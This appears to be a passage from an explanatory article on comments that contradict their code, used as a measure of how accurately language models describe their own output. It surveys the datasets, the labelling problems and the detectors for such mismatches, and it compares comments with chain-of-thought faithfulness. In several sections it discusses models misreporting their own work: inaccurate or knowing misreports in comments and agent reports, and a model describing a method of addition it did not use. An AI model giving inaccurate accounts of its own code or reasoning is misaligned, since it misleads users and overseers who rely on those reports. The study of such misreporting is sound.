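# Comments That Contradict Their Code as a Measure of How Accurately Language Models Describe Their Own Output

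## What counts as a comment that contradicts its code

A comment is natural-language text in a computer program that the computer ignores. Programmers write comments to tell one another what a piece of code does, what it assumes, or why they wrote it that way. A docstring is a more formal, structured comment at the head of a function (a named piece of a program that takes inputs and does one job). *PEP 257* (Goodger and van Rossum, 2001), which sets out the docstring conventions for the programming language Python, recommends that a function's docstring summarise its behaviour and cover its arguments, return value, side effects and the errors it can raise. Java's counterpart, Javadoc, uses tags such as @param and @return to mark descriptions of inputs and outputs. Python does keep docstrings in memory while a program runs, so other software can read them, but a function normally computes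 the same thing whatever its docstring contains.

A false comment breaks nothing directly, but it does harm later, when a programmer believes it. Python's style guide, *PEP 0008*, includes the rule "Comments that contradict the code are worse than no comments." Radmanesh, Imani and colleagues (2024) found some evidence of this harm in *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing*. In the change histories of Apache's open-source projects, changes that left comment and code inconsistent were around 1.5 times more likely to lead to a bug than consistent ones. The figure is a correlation, and a language model, GPT-3.5, judged which changes were inconsistent.

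Language models now write code, usually with comments. When the same model writes both, the comment is a self-description, a statement by the model about its own output, and readers can check it against the code. A model's summary of a proposed change is also a self-description, as is a coding agent's report to its user on what it changed and tested.

### The definition

Zhong, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *CCISOLVER*, write inconsistency as an inequality. A programmer changes a method M (Java's word for a function that belongs to a class) into a new version M′, and leaves the comment C as it was. The comment is then inconsistent with the code if

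$$f(M') \neq g(C)$$

where f(M′) is what the modified code actually does and g(C) is what the comment means. In their opening example, from the project spring-data-mongodb, a developer edited a method to work on objects of the type "Document", while the comment above it still describes an object of the type "DBObject".

A programmer can find f(M′) for a given input by running the code, but finding g(C) requires a reader to interpret the comment, and readers can differ. The inequality also shouldn't be read strictly, because a one-line summary never contains everything a method does, and almost every comment would then count as inconsistent. It makes more sense to treat g(C) as a set of claims and to call the comment inconsistent when the code's behaviour makes at least one of them false.

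That is close to the standard Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) use in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*. They count a comment as factually accurate if no sentence or phrase in it falsely describes the code's behaviour or intent. They prefer this yes-or-no judgment to the rating scales used in earlier studies, because it is unclear what an average score of 3.41 means for a programmer who has to rely on the comments. The drawback is that a long docstring with one wrong clause is judged as inaccurate as one that is wrong throughout.

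"Accurate", applied to a self-description, means that it matches the output or actions it describes. A misreport is an inaccurate self-description, whatever its cause.

### Omissions, vague comments and unmet intentions

Many bad comments don't contradict their code. *DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) sorts mismatches between code and documentation into three classes and counts only two as errors. In a direct mismatch, the documentation and the code conflict. For example, the documentation of a function in the project Hoppscotch says it returns the highest "OrderIndex" plus one, but the code returns the highest "OrderIndex" itself. In an over-promise, the documentation describes behaviour that the code lacks. The docstring of a function in the data-analysis library pandas describes storing a "True" value for every successful use of a certain tool, but the function only switches on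 a test mode and empties a list. In an under-promise, which isn't counted as an error, the documentation omits something the code does. Code in the text-recognition program Tesseract moves to the start of a list before fetching an item, and its documentation doesn't mention the move. Xu and colleagues think a programmer who uses the function doesn't need to know this. Documentation is supposed to be shorter than code, so a detector that reports every omission will report nearly every function.

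A vague comment such as "handles the input appropriately" rules nothing out, so no code can contradict it and a detector has nothing to find. This is a weakness of using accuracy to measure models, because a model that wrote only vague comments would never misreport anything, yet its comments would be useless to readers.

Some comments state an intention that the code fails to meet, and in these cases the comment may be right and the code wrong. *iComment* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2007), the first tool to compare free-text comments with code automatically, found two similar cases involving a lock, which stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. In the Linux kernel, a comment said that any code calling a certain function must hold a lock first, and one caller didn't. The Linux developers agreed that this was a bug and fixed the code. In the browser project Mozilla,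 a comment stated a similar requirement, and the calling code released the lock just before the call. The Mozilla developers replied that the code was fine and that they should have deleted the comment. Of the 60 inconsistencies the tool found in four large programs, Tan and colleagues attributed 33 to bugs and 27 to bad comments, though developers had confirmed only 19 of these verdicts. Xu and colleagues don't judge which is wrong, because the text of a function and its documentation often aren't enough to tell.

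Docstring conventions add to the difficulty. Goodger and van Rossum want one-line docstrings phrased as commands ("Return the pathname"), but a command can be read equally naturally as an instruction to whoever writes the function or as a description of the finished function.

A comment can also match code that is itself wrong. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) tests comments generated from buggy code. These comments document the buggy logic, and they did not help models trained to repair the bugs and sometimes misled them. They could still be accurate descriptions of the code. The question here is whether a model describes its own output correctly, so a comment should be judged against the code as written, not against what the code was meant to do. If the comment and the code disagree, the model has described the code incorrectly, regardless of which one is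 later fixed.

### How comments go wrong

Among human programmers, these contradictions usually arise when somebody edits the code without updating the comment. Wen, Nagy and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Code-Comment Inconsistencies*, point out that keeping comments up to date takes substantial time and attention, and Tan and colleagues note that developers may lack the motivation or the time, or may forget. Testing before release catches some errors in the code but doesn't check the comments.

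Panthaplackel, Li and colleagues (2020) built their approach on this history in *Deep Just-In-Time Inconsistency Detection Between Comments and Source Code*. In one of their examples, a method called "nodeIds" returned an array, as its comment stated, until a developer changed it to return a set. They distinguish between just-in-time detection, which uses the code before and after an edit to determine whether the edit has made the comment false, and post-hoc detection, which uses only the current comment and code.

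A detector's precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and its recall is the share of real inconsistencies it flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high. Panthaplackel and colleagues trained one design of neural network for each of the two settings and tested both on a curated sample of 300 comments, half of them inconsistent.

| Setting | Precision | Recall | F1 |
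|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | 53.7% | 77.3% | 63.3% |
| Just-in-time | 87.1% | 79.6% | 83.1% |

The post-hoc result is worse than it looks. On a sample that is half inconsistent, a detector that raised an alarm on every comment would have 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of about 67%. Most of what the better network had learned evidently came from seeing the edit. (The curation of the sample matters too, since Zhong and colleagues later judged 274 of 600 "inconsistent" labels from the full dataset to be wrong.)

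Recall is also much harder to measure than precision. Xu and colleagues ran their detector on 1,991 functions from 20 popular projects and checked its alarms by hand, which took 5 to 15 minutes each. The precision was 0.63. They could not compute recall for these functions because nobody had examined the ones that raised no alarm. They found real errors in 11% of the functions and present this as a lower bound on the rate in code that people wrote and maintain.

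People also write comments that are wrong from the start, without any later edit to the code. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) describes a function in a widely used Apache library that checks whether a text starts with any of several prefixes. According to its documentation, the check ignored capitalization, but the code was case-sensitive. The likely cause was copying and pasting from a neighbouring function, so the comment had probably never been true.

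For a language model this second kind of history is the ordinary one. A model produces text piece by piece, each piece conditioned on what came before, and comments and code come out in the same stream. As Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Itself While Coding*, put it, the model reads its own comments as context for the code that follows. No earlier version exists in which the comment was true. The definition from Zhong and colleagues, with its step from M to M′, doesn't strictly cover such a case, and one has to drop the edit and ask only whether f(M) makes some claim in g(C) false. A detector for freshly generated code is also stuck with the post-hoc setting. (When a coding agent edits an existing program, both versions are available again.)

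Models can write a wrong comment even when they can see the code. Kang and colleagues gave models existing Java methods and asked for documentation. One method returned the special value "not a number" if a certain parameter was zero or negative. The model correctly recognised what the parameter was, but wrote that the method throws an exception if the parameter is not positive. This error can't be explained by someone forgetting to update the comment over months of maintenance. But the models were describing other people's code, so the example shows only that a model can misdescribe code it has just read.

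### Three questions about one function

In this invented example, a model wrote the whole function below, from top to bottom, after a user asked for a way to download a page over an unreliable connection.

```python
def fetch(url):
    """Fetch a page. On failure, retry three times,
    doubling the wait each time."""
    for attempt in range(4):
        try:
            return download(url)
        except ConnectionError:
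            if attempt == 3:
                raise
            time.sleep(1)
```

The loop makes one attempt and up to three retries, as described in the docstring, but the last line waits one second every time. Doubling from one second would give waits of one, two and four seconds. Programmers double the wait to give an overloaded server time to recover, so someone who trusts this docstring may send the server requests faster than they think.

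The comment is inaccurate. It makes two claims about retrying, and one false claim is enough to fail the yes-or-no standard. Anyone can confirm the error by reading the last line, or by running the function with a download that always fails and recording the waits. Deleting the words about doubling would make the comment match the code, as would replacing the fixed one-second wait with one that doubles. The check doesn't depend on which repair is right, and it needs no information about the model.

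Whether the comment influenced the code is a separate question from whether it is accurate. A comment can be true without affecting the code, and this one may have shaped most of the code below it despite being false. The docstring came first, so it was part of the text from which the model produced the loop. The words "retry three times" may have determined the loop's length, or the model might have written the same loop under any docstring, or under none. The finished function can't show which. Finding out would require an intervention, such as changing "three" to "five" in the docstring, having the model write the body again many times, and checking whether the loop changes.

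A knowing misreport is one whose falsity the model can be shown to have represented when it wrote it. To represent something here means to carry information about it in the internal activity that produces the text. The code alone can prove that a comment is a misreport, but not that the misreport was knowing. Suppose a model writes the comment "doubling the wait" and then writes code that always waits one second. The code did not exist when the model wrote the comment, and the model may not have planned it in enough detail to settle whether the wait would double. If the model had written the same sentence afterwards, in a summary for the user, the true answer would have been in the preceding text, but that still would not prove that the model had picked it up. Asking the model later whether the wait doubles gives only weak evidence, because a correct answer may only show that it can work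 this out when asked.

### Comments and chains of thought

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. People often read it as an account of how the model reached the answer, and they call it "faithful" if it deserves to be read that way. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define an interpretation as faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, a definition that appears in a prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) break this into conditions. They require that the stated steps matter to the answer, that the answer depend on them, and that they disclose every critical cause. They also say the reasoning should be sound, but acknowledge that a model may reason badly and report it faithfully. *Faithfulness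 as Information Flow* (2026) has a more mechanical definition, in which the prompt must affect the answer through the written reasoning, and any route that bypasses the text counts as unfaithful.

Under both of these accounts, reasoning text fails if it played no part in producing the answer, even if it is sensible. A comment, however, can be accurate without having influenced anything.

The larger difference is that a comment describes visible code, while a chain of thought is supposed to describe a computation inside the model, which nobody can simply read. Barez and colleagues recount a case in which the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers who traced its internal activity found it combining something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size with features that do addition. When they asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying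 the one, as children learn to do at school. Both methods give 95, so the researchers needed specialised tools to tell which one the model had used, whereas the last line of the retry function was enough to check its comment.

Some researchers doubt that a chain of thought is about anything. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites the view of Levy and colleagues that it may be better to regard a chain of thought as an "externalized computational state", closer to working on scratch paper than to a report. On that view, it is partly a mistake to ask whether the text accurately describes the computation, though one can still ask what the text does.

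Some comments give reasons, so they don't fit neatly into either kind of text. Pan and colleagues separate comments that describe what the code does, such as "Sort the array", from comments that explain a choice, such as "Use dynamic programming because subproblems repeat". A programmer can check whether the code uses dynamic programming (which stores the solutions of smaller problems for reuse) and whether the subproblems repeat. But the code doesn't show whether the model chose the technique for that reason, because that depends on the model's hidden computation.

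## How datasets of inconsistent comments are built

Researchers need thousands of labelled comments to train a detector and at least a few hundred to test it. A programmer needs a few minutes to check each comment, and experienced programmers are expensive, so most researchers infer the labels from the histories of open-source projects, in which developers have been correcting comments for decades.

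### From commits to labels

Programmers save their work in commits, each of which records one set of changes to a project. Panthaplackel and colleagues mined commits to build JITDATA, a Java dataset that many later detectors have used. For every commit that modified a method, they extracted the comment and the method before the commit, (C₁, M₁), and after it, (C₂, M₂). They then applied a simple rule:

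- If C₁ ≠ C₂, they assumed that the developer changed the comment because the new code would otherwise have made it false. They labelled the old comment C₁ inconsistent with the new method M₂.
- If C₁ = C₂, they assumed that the developer would have changed the comment if it had become false. They labelled it consistent with M₂.

In one consistent example, from the project Alluxio, a developer changed the type of a method's argument from plain text to "PropertyKey". The comment described the argument as the key to look up, which was still true, so the developer left the comment unchanged.

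Developers also edit comments for reasons unrelated to the code, so Panthaplackel and colleagues filtered out spelling corrections and reformatting. They kept an @return comment, or a summary (the first sentence of a method's description), only if the commit changed a return statement or the return type, and an @param comment only if it changed an argument's name or type. The finished dataset has 40,688 examples from 1,518 projects: 19,580 @return comments, 10,610 @param comments and 10,498 summaries. No project appears in both the training and test data, so a detector can't score well by memorising one team's habits.

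These filters remove noise, but they also narrow the kinds of inconsistency in the dataset. Suppose a developer changes only the waiting time in a retry function like the one in the previous section, making the function's summary false. The dataset would not include this example because the edit doesn't change a return statement.

The examples labelled inconsistent are also slightly artificial. The developer updated the comment in the same commit as the code, so no version of the project contained C₁ above M₂. The pair shows what would have happened if the developer had forgotten to update the comment. When a developer did forget, the comment stayed the same, so the rule labels the pair consistent.

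Liu, Xia and colleagues describe a case like this from Apache Kafka in *Just-In-Time Obsolete Comment Detection and Update*. A method's comment correctly stated that it collected performance figures from one kind of client program. Two later commits added other kinds of client without updating the comment, which stayed out of date for eight months. The rule would label the comment consistent after both commits. Panthaplackel and colleagues acknowledge the problem and tried to limit it by taking consistent examples only from popular projects, which they expected to be better maintained.

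### What balanced classes hide

Half of the examples in JITDATA are inconsistent because Panthaplackel and colleagues discarded most of the consistent ones. Before that step, they had 182,701 examples, of which 21,218 (11.6%) were labeled inconsistent. The share was 22% for @param comments and 8% for summaries. They balanced the classes because a detector that labeled every example consistent would otherwise have been right 88% of the time.

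Balancing makes sense for training, but it makes precision look much better than it would be in use. If a share π of comments is inconsistent, and a detector has recall R and raises a false alarm on a share F of the consistent comments, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

The just-in-time detector in the previous section had a precision of 87.1% and a recall of 79.6% on a balanced sample, so F is about 11.8%. If R and F stayed the same but 11.6% of comments were inconsistent, its precision would be about 47%, and more than half of its alarms would be false.

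Liu and colleagues left their own dataset, which later papers call OCDDATA, unbalanced. It has 4.2 million examples from 1,496 Java projects. They split each method's description into sentences, matched old sentences to new ones, and labelled a sentence obsolete if anything but its punctuation had changed. They found about one changed sentence for every 38 unchanged ones. At that rate, the detector above would have a precision of about 15%, but the comparison is rough because the detector judged whole comments or tags rather than single sentences.

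The figures of 11.6% and one in 39 measure how often developers changed a comment in the commits that the researchers selected, not the real rate of inconsistency. They include harmless rewording and leave out comments that developers forgot to update. The JITDATA figure also includes 7,239 changed @return comments from an earlier dataset, which raises it. Liu and colleagues removed sentences that had changed by more than 12 words or by more than about two-thirds of their length, because they considered these rewrites rather than updates. A badly wrong sentence may need such a rewrite, so their dataset leans towards small errors. Kiecker and colleagues say that the true rate in real projects is unknown, and that estimating it would take either a very large manual inspection or a better detector than any available.

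### How many of the labels are wrong

Zhong and colleagues checked 600 JITDATA examples labeled inconsistent, 200 for each type of comment, and found that 274 of the labels (45.67%) were wrong. Summaries had the most wrong labels, with 111. Two programmers with more than seven years' experience judged each example separately and then discussed their disagreements. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement.

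In 219 of the 274 cases, or 80%, the developer had only added or removed information. For example:

| | Comment |
|---|---|
| Before the commit | Removes the account with the primary key from the database. |
| After the commit | Removes the account from the database. |

The shorter comment is less specific, but the edit doesn't suggest that the longer one had become false. The other 55 wrong labels came from corrected typos, changed capitalization, and small changes of wording such as "Check" to "Checks". The filters that Panthaplackel and colleagues designed to catch such edits missed some of them.

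Panthaplackel and colleagues had found 26% to 28% of the inconsistent examples unusable when one of them cleaned a sample for testing. That figure includes useless comments such as "document me" as well as wrong labels. The two teams probably disagree so much because they used different standards. Zhong and colleagues require a factual contradiction, so a comment that has become less complete doesn't count. A programmer who asks whether the comment needed updating would accept many more of the original labels.

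The stricter standard is hard to apply consistently. For example, Zhong and colleagues count as a real inconsistency a comment saying that a method finds annotations "for a class and its superclasses". After the commit, the method searched interfaces too, and the developer added "or interfaces" to the comment. The old comment didn't say that the method searched only classes and superclasses, so by the definition in the previous section this is an omission. Another annotator could reasonably have put it among the 219 cases of added information.

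Label errors also affect how well detectors work. In *Data Quality Matters*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2023) corrected 0.22% of the labels in an existing benchmark and reduced the data by 15%, and the accuracy of existing detectors rose by up to 10.7%. Because they made both changes together, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the corrected labels.

Zhong and colleagues audited only the inconsistent labels. Panthaplackel and colleagues had found that 8% to 12% of the consistent examples in their sample were also unusable. This error rate is lower, but there were almost eight times as many consistent examples before balancing, so they could include many comments that developers forgot to update.

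### Cleaning by vote

Zhong and colleagues then cleaned JITDATA to make a new dataset, CCIBench. They removed 337 duplicates, which left 40,351 examples, and wrote rules to catch superficial edits. One rule treats a change to a single word as a typo correction if the old and new spellings differ by fewer than four characters and the old word doesn't appear in the old code. The last condition is needed because a one-letter change can matter when the word names something in the program. Similar rules remove changes to capitalization, to small words such as "the" and "in", and to grammatical form.

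Rules of this kind can't deal with added or removed information, because that requires comparing the comment with the code. Zhong and colleagues used three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) to make this comparison. They gave each model the comment, the new code and four worked examples, and instructed it to answer "inconsistent" only if the comment factually contradicted the return type, the method's signature (its name and inputs) or the logic of the code. An example stayed in the dataset if at least two of the three models answered "inconsistent".

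CCIBench has 22,360 examples. Half of the 2,130 test examples are consistent comments, even though Zhong and colleagues call all the examples "verified CCI cases". The rest of the dataset is probably split in half too. If it is, the cleaning kept about 55% of the inconsistent labels in JITDATA, close to the 54% that the human auditors had upheld. The match is worse for individual types of comment. On the same assumption, the cleaning kept only about 35% of the inconsistent summaries, while the auditors had upheld 44.5% of those they checked. The models, or the rules applied before them, seem to have rejected a larger share of the inconsistent labels on free-text descriptions of what a method does than the auditors did.

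Voting reduces errors only if the models make different mistakes. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they always fail on the same examples, the majority is no more accurate than one model. Zhong and colleagues chose models from different companies to make shared errors less likely, but they don't report how often the three models were wrong on the same example.

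Language models probably share some errors. Kiecker and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini about the prefix-checking function from the previous section, whose documentation wrongly said that it ignored capitalization. The model usually found no inconsistency, because the comparison happens in another function that this one calls. Voters that see only one method would probably miss it too, and the example would be dropped from the dataset. Cleaning a dataset this way removes inconsistencies that language models tend to miss, so detectors built on language models will score better on it than they should.

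Zhong and colleagues also test two of the voters, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, as detectors on CCIBench, so these two are scored against labels they helped choose. They still scored below the best detectors trained for the task. The models were given the new code but not the edit, so they had less information than a just-in-time detector gets.

The wording of the prompt also affects the labels. A sample answer printed with the prompt gives the label "inconsistent" to a comment that describes the return value as "a collection of wires" where the code returns a Map, a Java structure that links keys to values. The label is correct if "collection" means Java's Collection type, but in ordinary English a map of wires is a collection of wires, and few readers would feel misled.

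For the 300 most reliable examples in the test set, Zhong and colleagues took inconsistent cases on which all three models agreed and had two people confirm them. Their agreement was 0.95, compared with 0.76 in the original audit. Some of the improvement probably comes from selection, because examples on which three models agree are likely to be easy for people too.

### Labels from fixes, injected errors and hand annotation

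Kiecker and colleagues wanted examples that they could run. JITDATA doesn't include the surrounding project or identify the original commits, so nobody can compile and test its methods. (Kiecker and colleagues incorrectly describe its labels as coming from commits that changed only documentation. Panthaplackel and colleagues required the method to change.) Kiecker's team searched 28 Java projects for commits that mentioned "Javadoc" and read 4,474 of them, looking for ones in which a developer had corrected a false statement in a method's documentation without changing its code. They ignored typos, changed links, newly added documentation and simple renaming.

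This search produced 107 methods from 55 commits. Kiecker and colleagues got 71 of them running, some in versions of projects up to twenty years old. These false comments sat above the code in the project until a developer noticed and fixed them, unlike the inconsistent pairs in JITDATA. The corrected version of each method supplies a matching consistent example, so researchers can check whether a detector stops flagging the method once the comment is fixed. To make inconsistencies rarer, as they are in practice, they added 743 other documented methods from the same classes, for a total of 814 consistent examples. They assumed that a developer who had just corrected one comment in a class would have left few false ones nearby. They admit that this is weaker evidence than a fix.

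The main drawback is that the dataset has only 71 examples. It also includes only errors that a developer noticed, described with the word "Javadoc", and blamed on the comment, so it omits cases where the developer decided the comment was right and fixed the code.

Researchers can produce as many inconsistent comments as they like by adding errors on purpose. Kiecker and colleagues discuss a dataset by Lee and colleagues, who started with Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, and made further artificial changes to the code. The changed code should no longer match its documentation, so the comments can supposedly be labelled inconsistent automatically. Kiecker and colleagues object that many bugs affect details the documentation never mentions, so the comment is still true. Artificial changes can also produce code that no programmer would write, and language models may have memorised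 the bugs in Defects4J because many papers discuss them.

Other researchers label inline comments, which sit among the lines of a function's body. One hand-labelled collection has 2,211 of them, including repaired versions of faulty comments. Its labels cover many "comment smells", such as vagueness, redundancy and contradiction, so a detector's overall score doesn't show how well it finds false comments.

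Other datasets contain suitable material but no labels. *CoDocBench* (Pai, Devanbu and Ahmed, 2025) has 4,573 cases in which a single commit changed both a function and its docstring, drawn from 200 popular Python projects. A researcher could treat each old docstring as inconsistent with the new code, but that would bring back the errors Zhong and colleagues found in JITDATA. CoDocBench also has no functions whose docstrings stayed the same, and about 60% of its cases come from 25 projects.

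A test by Pai and colleagues suggests that docstring edits follow code edits only loosely. They had models write one docstring for the old code and another for the new code, then checked whether each was closer in wording to the developers' docstring for the same version than to their docstring for the other version. Llama 3.1 405B got both right in only 331 of 2,273 cases, or 15%, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. It probably scored below chance because its two docstrings were often nearly identical, so both were closer to the same human version. Similarity of wording is a crude measure, but the result fits the audit of JITDATA, where many comment edits didn't correspond to any change in what the code did.

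| Dataset | Size | Language | Author of the comments | Source of labels | Known faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JITDATA | 40,688 | Java | Developers | Whether the comment changed with the code | 46% of audited inconsistent labels wrong; artificial balance; code can't run |
| OCDDATA | 4.2 million sentences | Java | Developers | Whether the sentence changed with the code | Rewording counts as obsolete; forgotten comments count as consistent; no large rewrites |
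| CCIBench | 22,360 | Java | Developers | JITDATA labels, filtered by rules and three models | Probably lacks cases that models miss; two voters are also among the tested detectors |
| Kiecker and colleagues | 71 inconsistent, 814 consistent | Java | Developers | Developers' own corrections | Small; only errors that developers noticed; 743 consistent labels rest on an assumption |
| Inline comment smells | 2,211 | Java and Python | Developers | Hand annotation | Contradiction is one category among many |
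| CoDocBench | 4,573 | Python | Developers | None | No unchanged docstrings; 25 projects supply 60% |

### The missing dataset

All six collections consist mostly of comments from human projects, and in most of them the supposed error arises when somebody edits the code. It is also becoming less certain that humans wrote the comments. *Code2Doc* (2025), a dataset of 13,358 documented functions in five languages, notes that no public dataset had combined quality control, duplicate removal and a check for machine-generated text. Projects mined in the last few years may therefore include unlabeled comments written by models.

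As of December 2026, there appears to be no public dataset in which one model wrote both the comments and the code during ordinary programming, with labels marking contradictions between them. Several recent projects come close. Kang and colleagues labelled 540 comments written by models, but the models were describing existing Java methods. Eghbali, Liu and Pradel (2026), in *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*, likewise had a model write docstrings for functions from existing Python projects. *DoGBench* (2026) tests whether coding agents can keep a project's user documentation up to date, and notes that the earlier documentation benchmarks it reviews never require a model to decide whether an update is needed.

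Zhong and colleagues had GPT-4o write both the comments and the code, to train their detector further on new examples similar to ones it had got wrong. In one sample output, the comment describes "a list of active user accounts", but the method returns a set. The prompt asked for examples that were either consistent or inconsistent, so this contradiction is not evidence of how often a model contradicts itself when asked to describe its code correctly.

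Mining commits can't provide labels for newly written functions, because they have no history of corrections. Injecting errors would provide labels, but only for mistakes researchers chose, not for those models make. Somebody has to compare the model's comments with its code, or run the code to check whether it behaves as the comments describe.

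## Classifiers and language models that read comment and code together

Many detectors take in the comment and the code as text and classify whether the two agree, without running the program. They therefore have to infer what the code does from how it is written.

### A network that compares the comment with an edit

Panthaplackel and colleagues built a network in 2020 that later papers call DeepJIT, and later detectors have kept its main idea. In the just-in-time setting, its input is a single sequence that represents the edit. Tags mark each stretch of code as kept, inserted, deleted, or replaced, and replacements show the old and new code side by side. For the Alluxio method described earlier, the sequence marks the opening of the method as kept, "String" as replaced by "PropertyKey", and a later call that turns the key back into text as inserted.

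A recurrent network processes the comment one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, in both directions, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and its surroundings. A similar network does the same for the edit. Another version represents the edit as a syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of the program nest, with every inserted, deleted or moved part marked. A hybrid version uses both the token sequence and the tree.

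Attention then links the comment to the code. For comment token i and code token j, the network computes

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

where q comes from the comment token, k and v come from the code token, and d is the length of the vectors. The weights a for one comment token add up to 1, so z is a mixture of the code tokens that match it best. In the "nodeIds" example, the word "array" in the comment could draw mainly on the place where the array type gives way to a set. A last recurrent network reads the comment again with these mixtures attached and outputs a probability that the comment is inconsistent.

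Seeing the edit helps because the comment was presumably true of the old code. The network only needs to detect whether the edit removed something the comment relies on, not work out everything the comment means and the code does. Even a crude rule can exploit this. Panthaplackel and colleagues tested a rule that flags a comment if it shares any word with the deleted code, and it was right 70.4% of the time on JITDATA's full test set. The best of their three post-hoc networks, which were given only the final code, was right 64.6% of the time.

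The edit is useful only if the detector keeps track of which tokens were removed and which were added. Another of their baselines averaged the vectors of all the code tokens, which blurs that distinction. It scored 69.8% with the final code and 69.6% with the edit.

Scores also varied widely by type of comment. With hand-made features added, such as whether a word occurs in both comment and code, the syntax-tree version reached an F1 of 91.7% on @param comments but only 70.6% on summaries. An @param comment often repeats a name or type from the code, so an edit to that name or type is a strong clue that the comment is now wrong. A summary describes what the method does, so an edit can make it false without changing any word the summary shares with the code.

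### Larger models trained on the same examples

Later detectors mostly replace the recurrent networks with models already trained on large collections of code. For *DocChecker*, Dau, Guo and Bui (2023) started with UniXcoder, a model with 124 million parameters, and trained it further on functions in six programming languages. They trained it to give matching code and comments similar vectors and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones, to classify pairs as matching or not, and to summarize functions. After final training on JITDATA, DocChecker judges whether a function and its comment are consistent, without needing to see an edit, and writes a replacement comment if they are not.

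On JITDATA's full test set, DocChecker reached an F1 of 74.3% and an accuracy of 72.3%. Much larger models did worse when Dau and colleagues only prompted them. GPT-3.5 had an accuracy of 64.6% without examples, and StarCoder, with 15 billion parameters, had 43.9%, which is lower than random guessing would get on a balanced test. DocChecker's advantage over smaller models is less certain, because the scores listed for CodeBERT are identical to those of the averaging baseline in the 2020 paper. DocChecker was therefore probably compared with a simplified use of CodeBERT.

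*Code Comment Inconsistency Detection and Rectification Using a Large Language Model*, by Rong, Yu and colleagues, presents C4RLLaMA, a model based on CodeLLaMA and trained on examples from JITDATA. Its input is a question about either whether the code is consistent with its comment or whether a tagged edit has made the comment inconsistent. Its output is a sentence with the verdict, followed by a corrected comment if one is needed. Human reviewers judged 65.0% of the rewritten comments correct in the just-in-time setting and 55.9% in the post-hoc setting.

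One training example printed in the paper has a label error. Its comment, which says that a method returns "ether a JSONObject or a JSONArry", is labeled "inconsistent", but the target answer corrects only the spelling. A detector trained on such examples learns to flag accurate comments.

Zhong and colleagues built CCISolver from two models, a detector and a fixer, because a large language model is slow and most comments in a project don't need rewriting. The detector uses UniXcoder for the comment and the code, and a recurrent network with attention for the tagged edit. Only the comments it flags go to the fixer, a language model with 14 billion parameters. Together, the two models took 0.62 seconds per comment on CCIBench's test set, compared with 0.96 seconds for C4RLLaMA. Half of the comments in that test set are inconsistent, so CCISolver should save more time in a real project, where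 fewer comments would reach the fixer.

The extra GPT-4o training examples mentioned in the previous section came in rounds, with each round modelled on a tenth of the examples the detector had just misclassified. Ten rounds raised F1 on CCIBench from 86.6% to 89.54%. Ten was the best of the five reported settings, so the final figure may be slightly too high. On JITDATA, the detector's F1 was 86.19%.

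Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen (2025), in *Larger Is Not Always Better*, got higher scores with a smaller change. Earlier detectors received the edit as one mixed sequence. Their detector, CARL-CCI, receives separate lists of removed and added tokens, followed by the comment and the full tagged edit. In one example, a method that handled an "HttpServletRequest" now handles an "AtmosphereRequest", but the comment still mentions "HttpServletRequest". The old type appears in the removed tokens and the comment but not in the added tokens, so the mismatch is easy to find.

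CARL-CCI reads this input with the 110-million-parameter encoder of CodeT5+. Its F1 was 90.89% on JITDATA and 93.38% on CCIBench. Nguyen and colleagues trained three models with about 7 billion parameters for the same task, and the best of them, Qwen2.5-Coder, reached 88.51% on CCIBench. Removing the separate lists lowered CARL-CCI's CCIBench score to 90.23%, while removing its other new feature, an additional training objective that pushes inconsistent comments and edits apart, lowered it only to 93.06%. With both removed, it scored 89.47%, still ahead of the larger models. Size isn't the only difference, however, because the larger models were compressed and only a small set of added parameters was trained.

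The table gives F1 on the full test sets. The CARL-CCI scores come from Nguyen and colleagues, and the rest come from tests by Zhong and colleagues, who rebuilt C4RLLaMA on a newer base model.

| Detector | Model | JITDATA | CCIBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJIT, syntax-tree version with features | Graph and recurrent networks | 82.1% | 87.9% |
| DocChecker | UniXcoder, 124 million parameters | 72.2% | 76.2% |
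| C4RLLaMA, rebuilt | Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 85.2% | 88.7% |
| CCISolver's detector | UniXcoder and a recurrent network | 86.2% | 89.5% |
| CARL-CCI | CodeT5+ encoder, 110 million | 90.9% | 93.4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted with four similar examples | Not trained for the task | 77.2% | 82.8% |

The 2020 network scored almost six points higher on the cleaner dataset, a bigger difference than the gap between it and CCISolver on either dataset. Some of the progress since 2020 therefore comes from better labels, or from a test that leaves out the harder cases.

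Both test sets are balanced, so even the best detector, CARL-CCI, would have lower precision where inconsistent comments are rarer. Its precision and recall on CCIBench imply that it wrongly flags about 6% of consistent comments. If 11.6% of comments were inconsistent, as in JITDATA before balancing, its precision would fall from 94% to about 67%.

### Why a plain prompt flags almost everything

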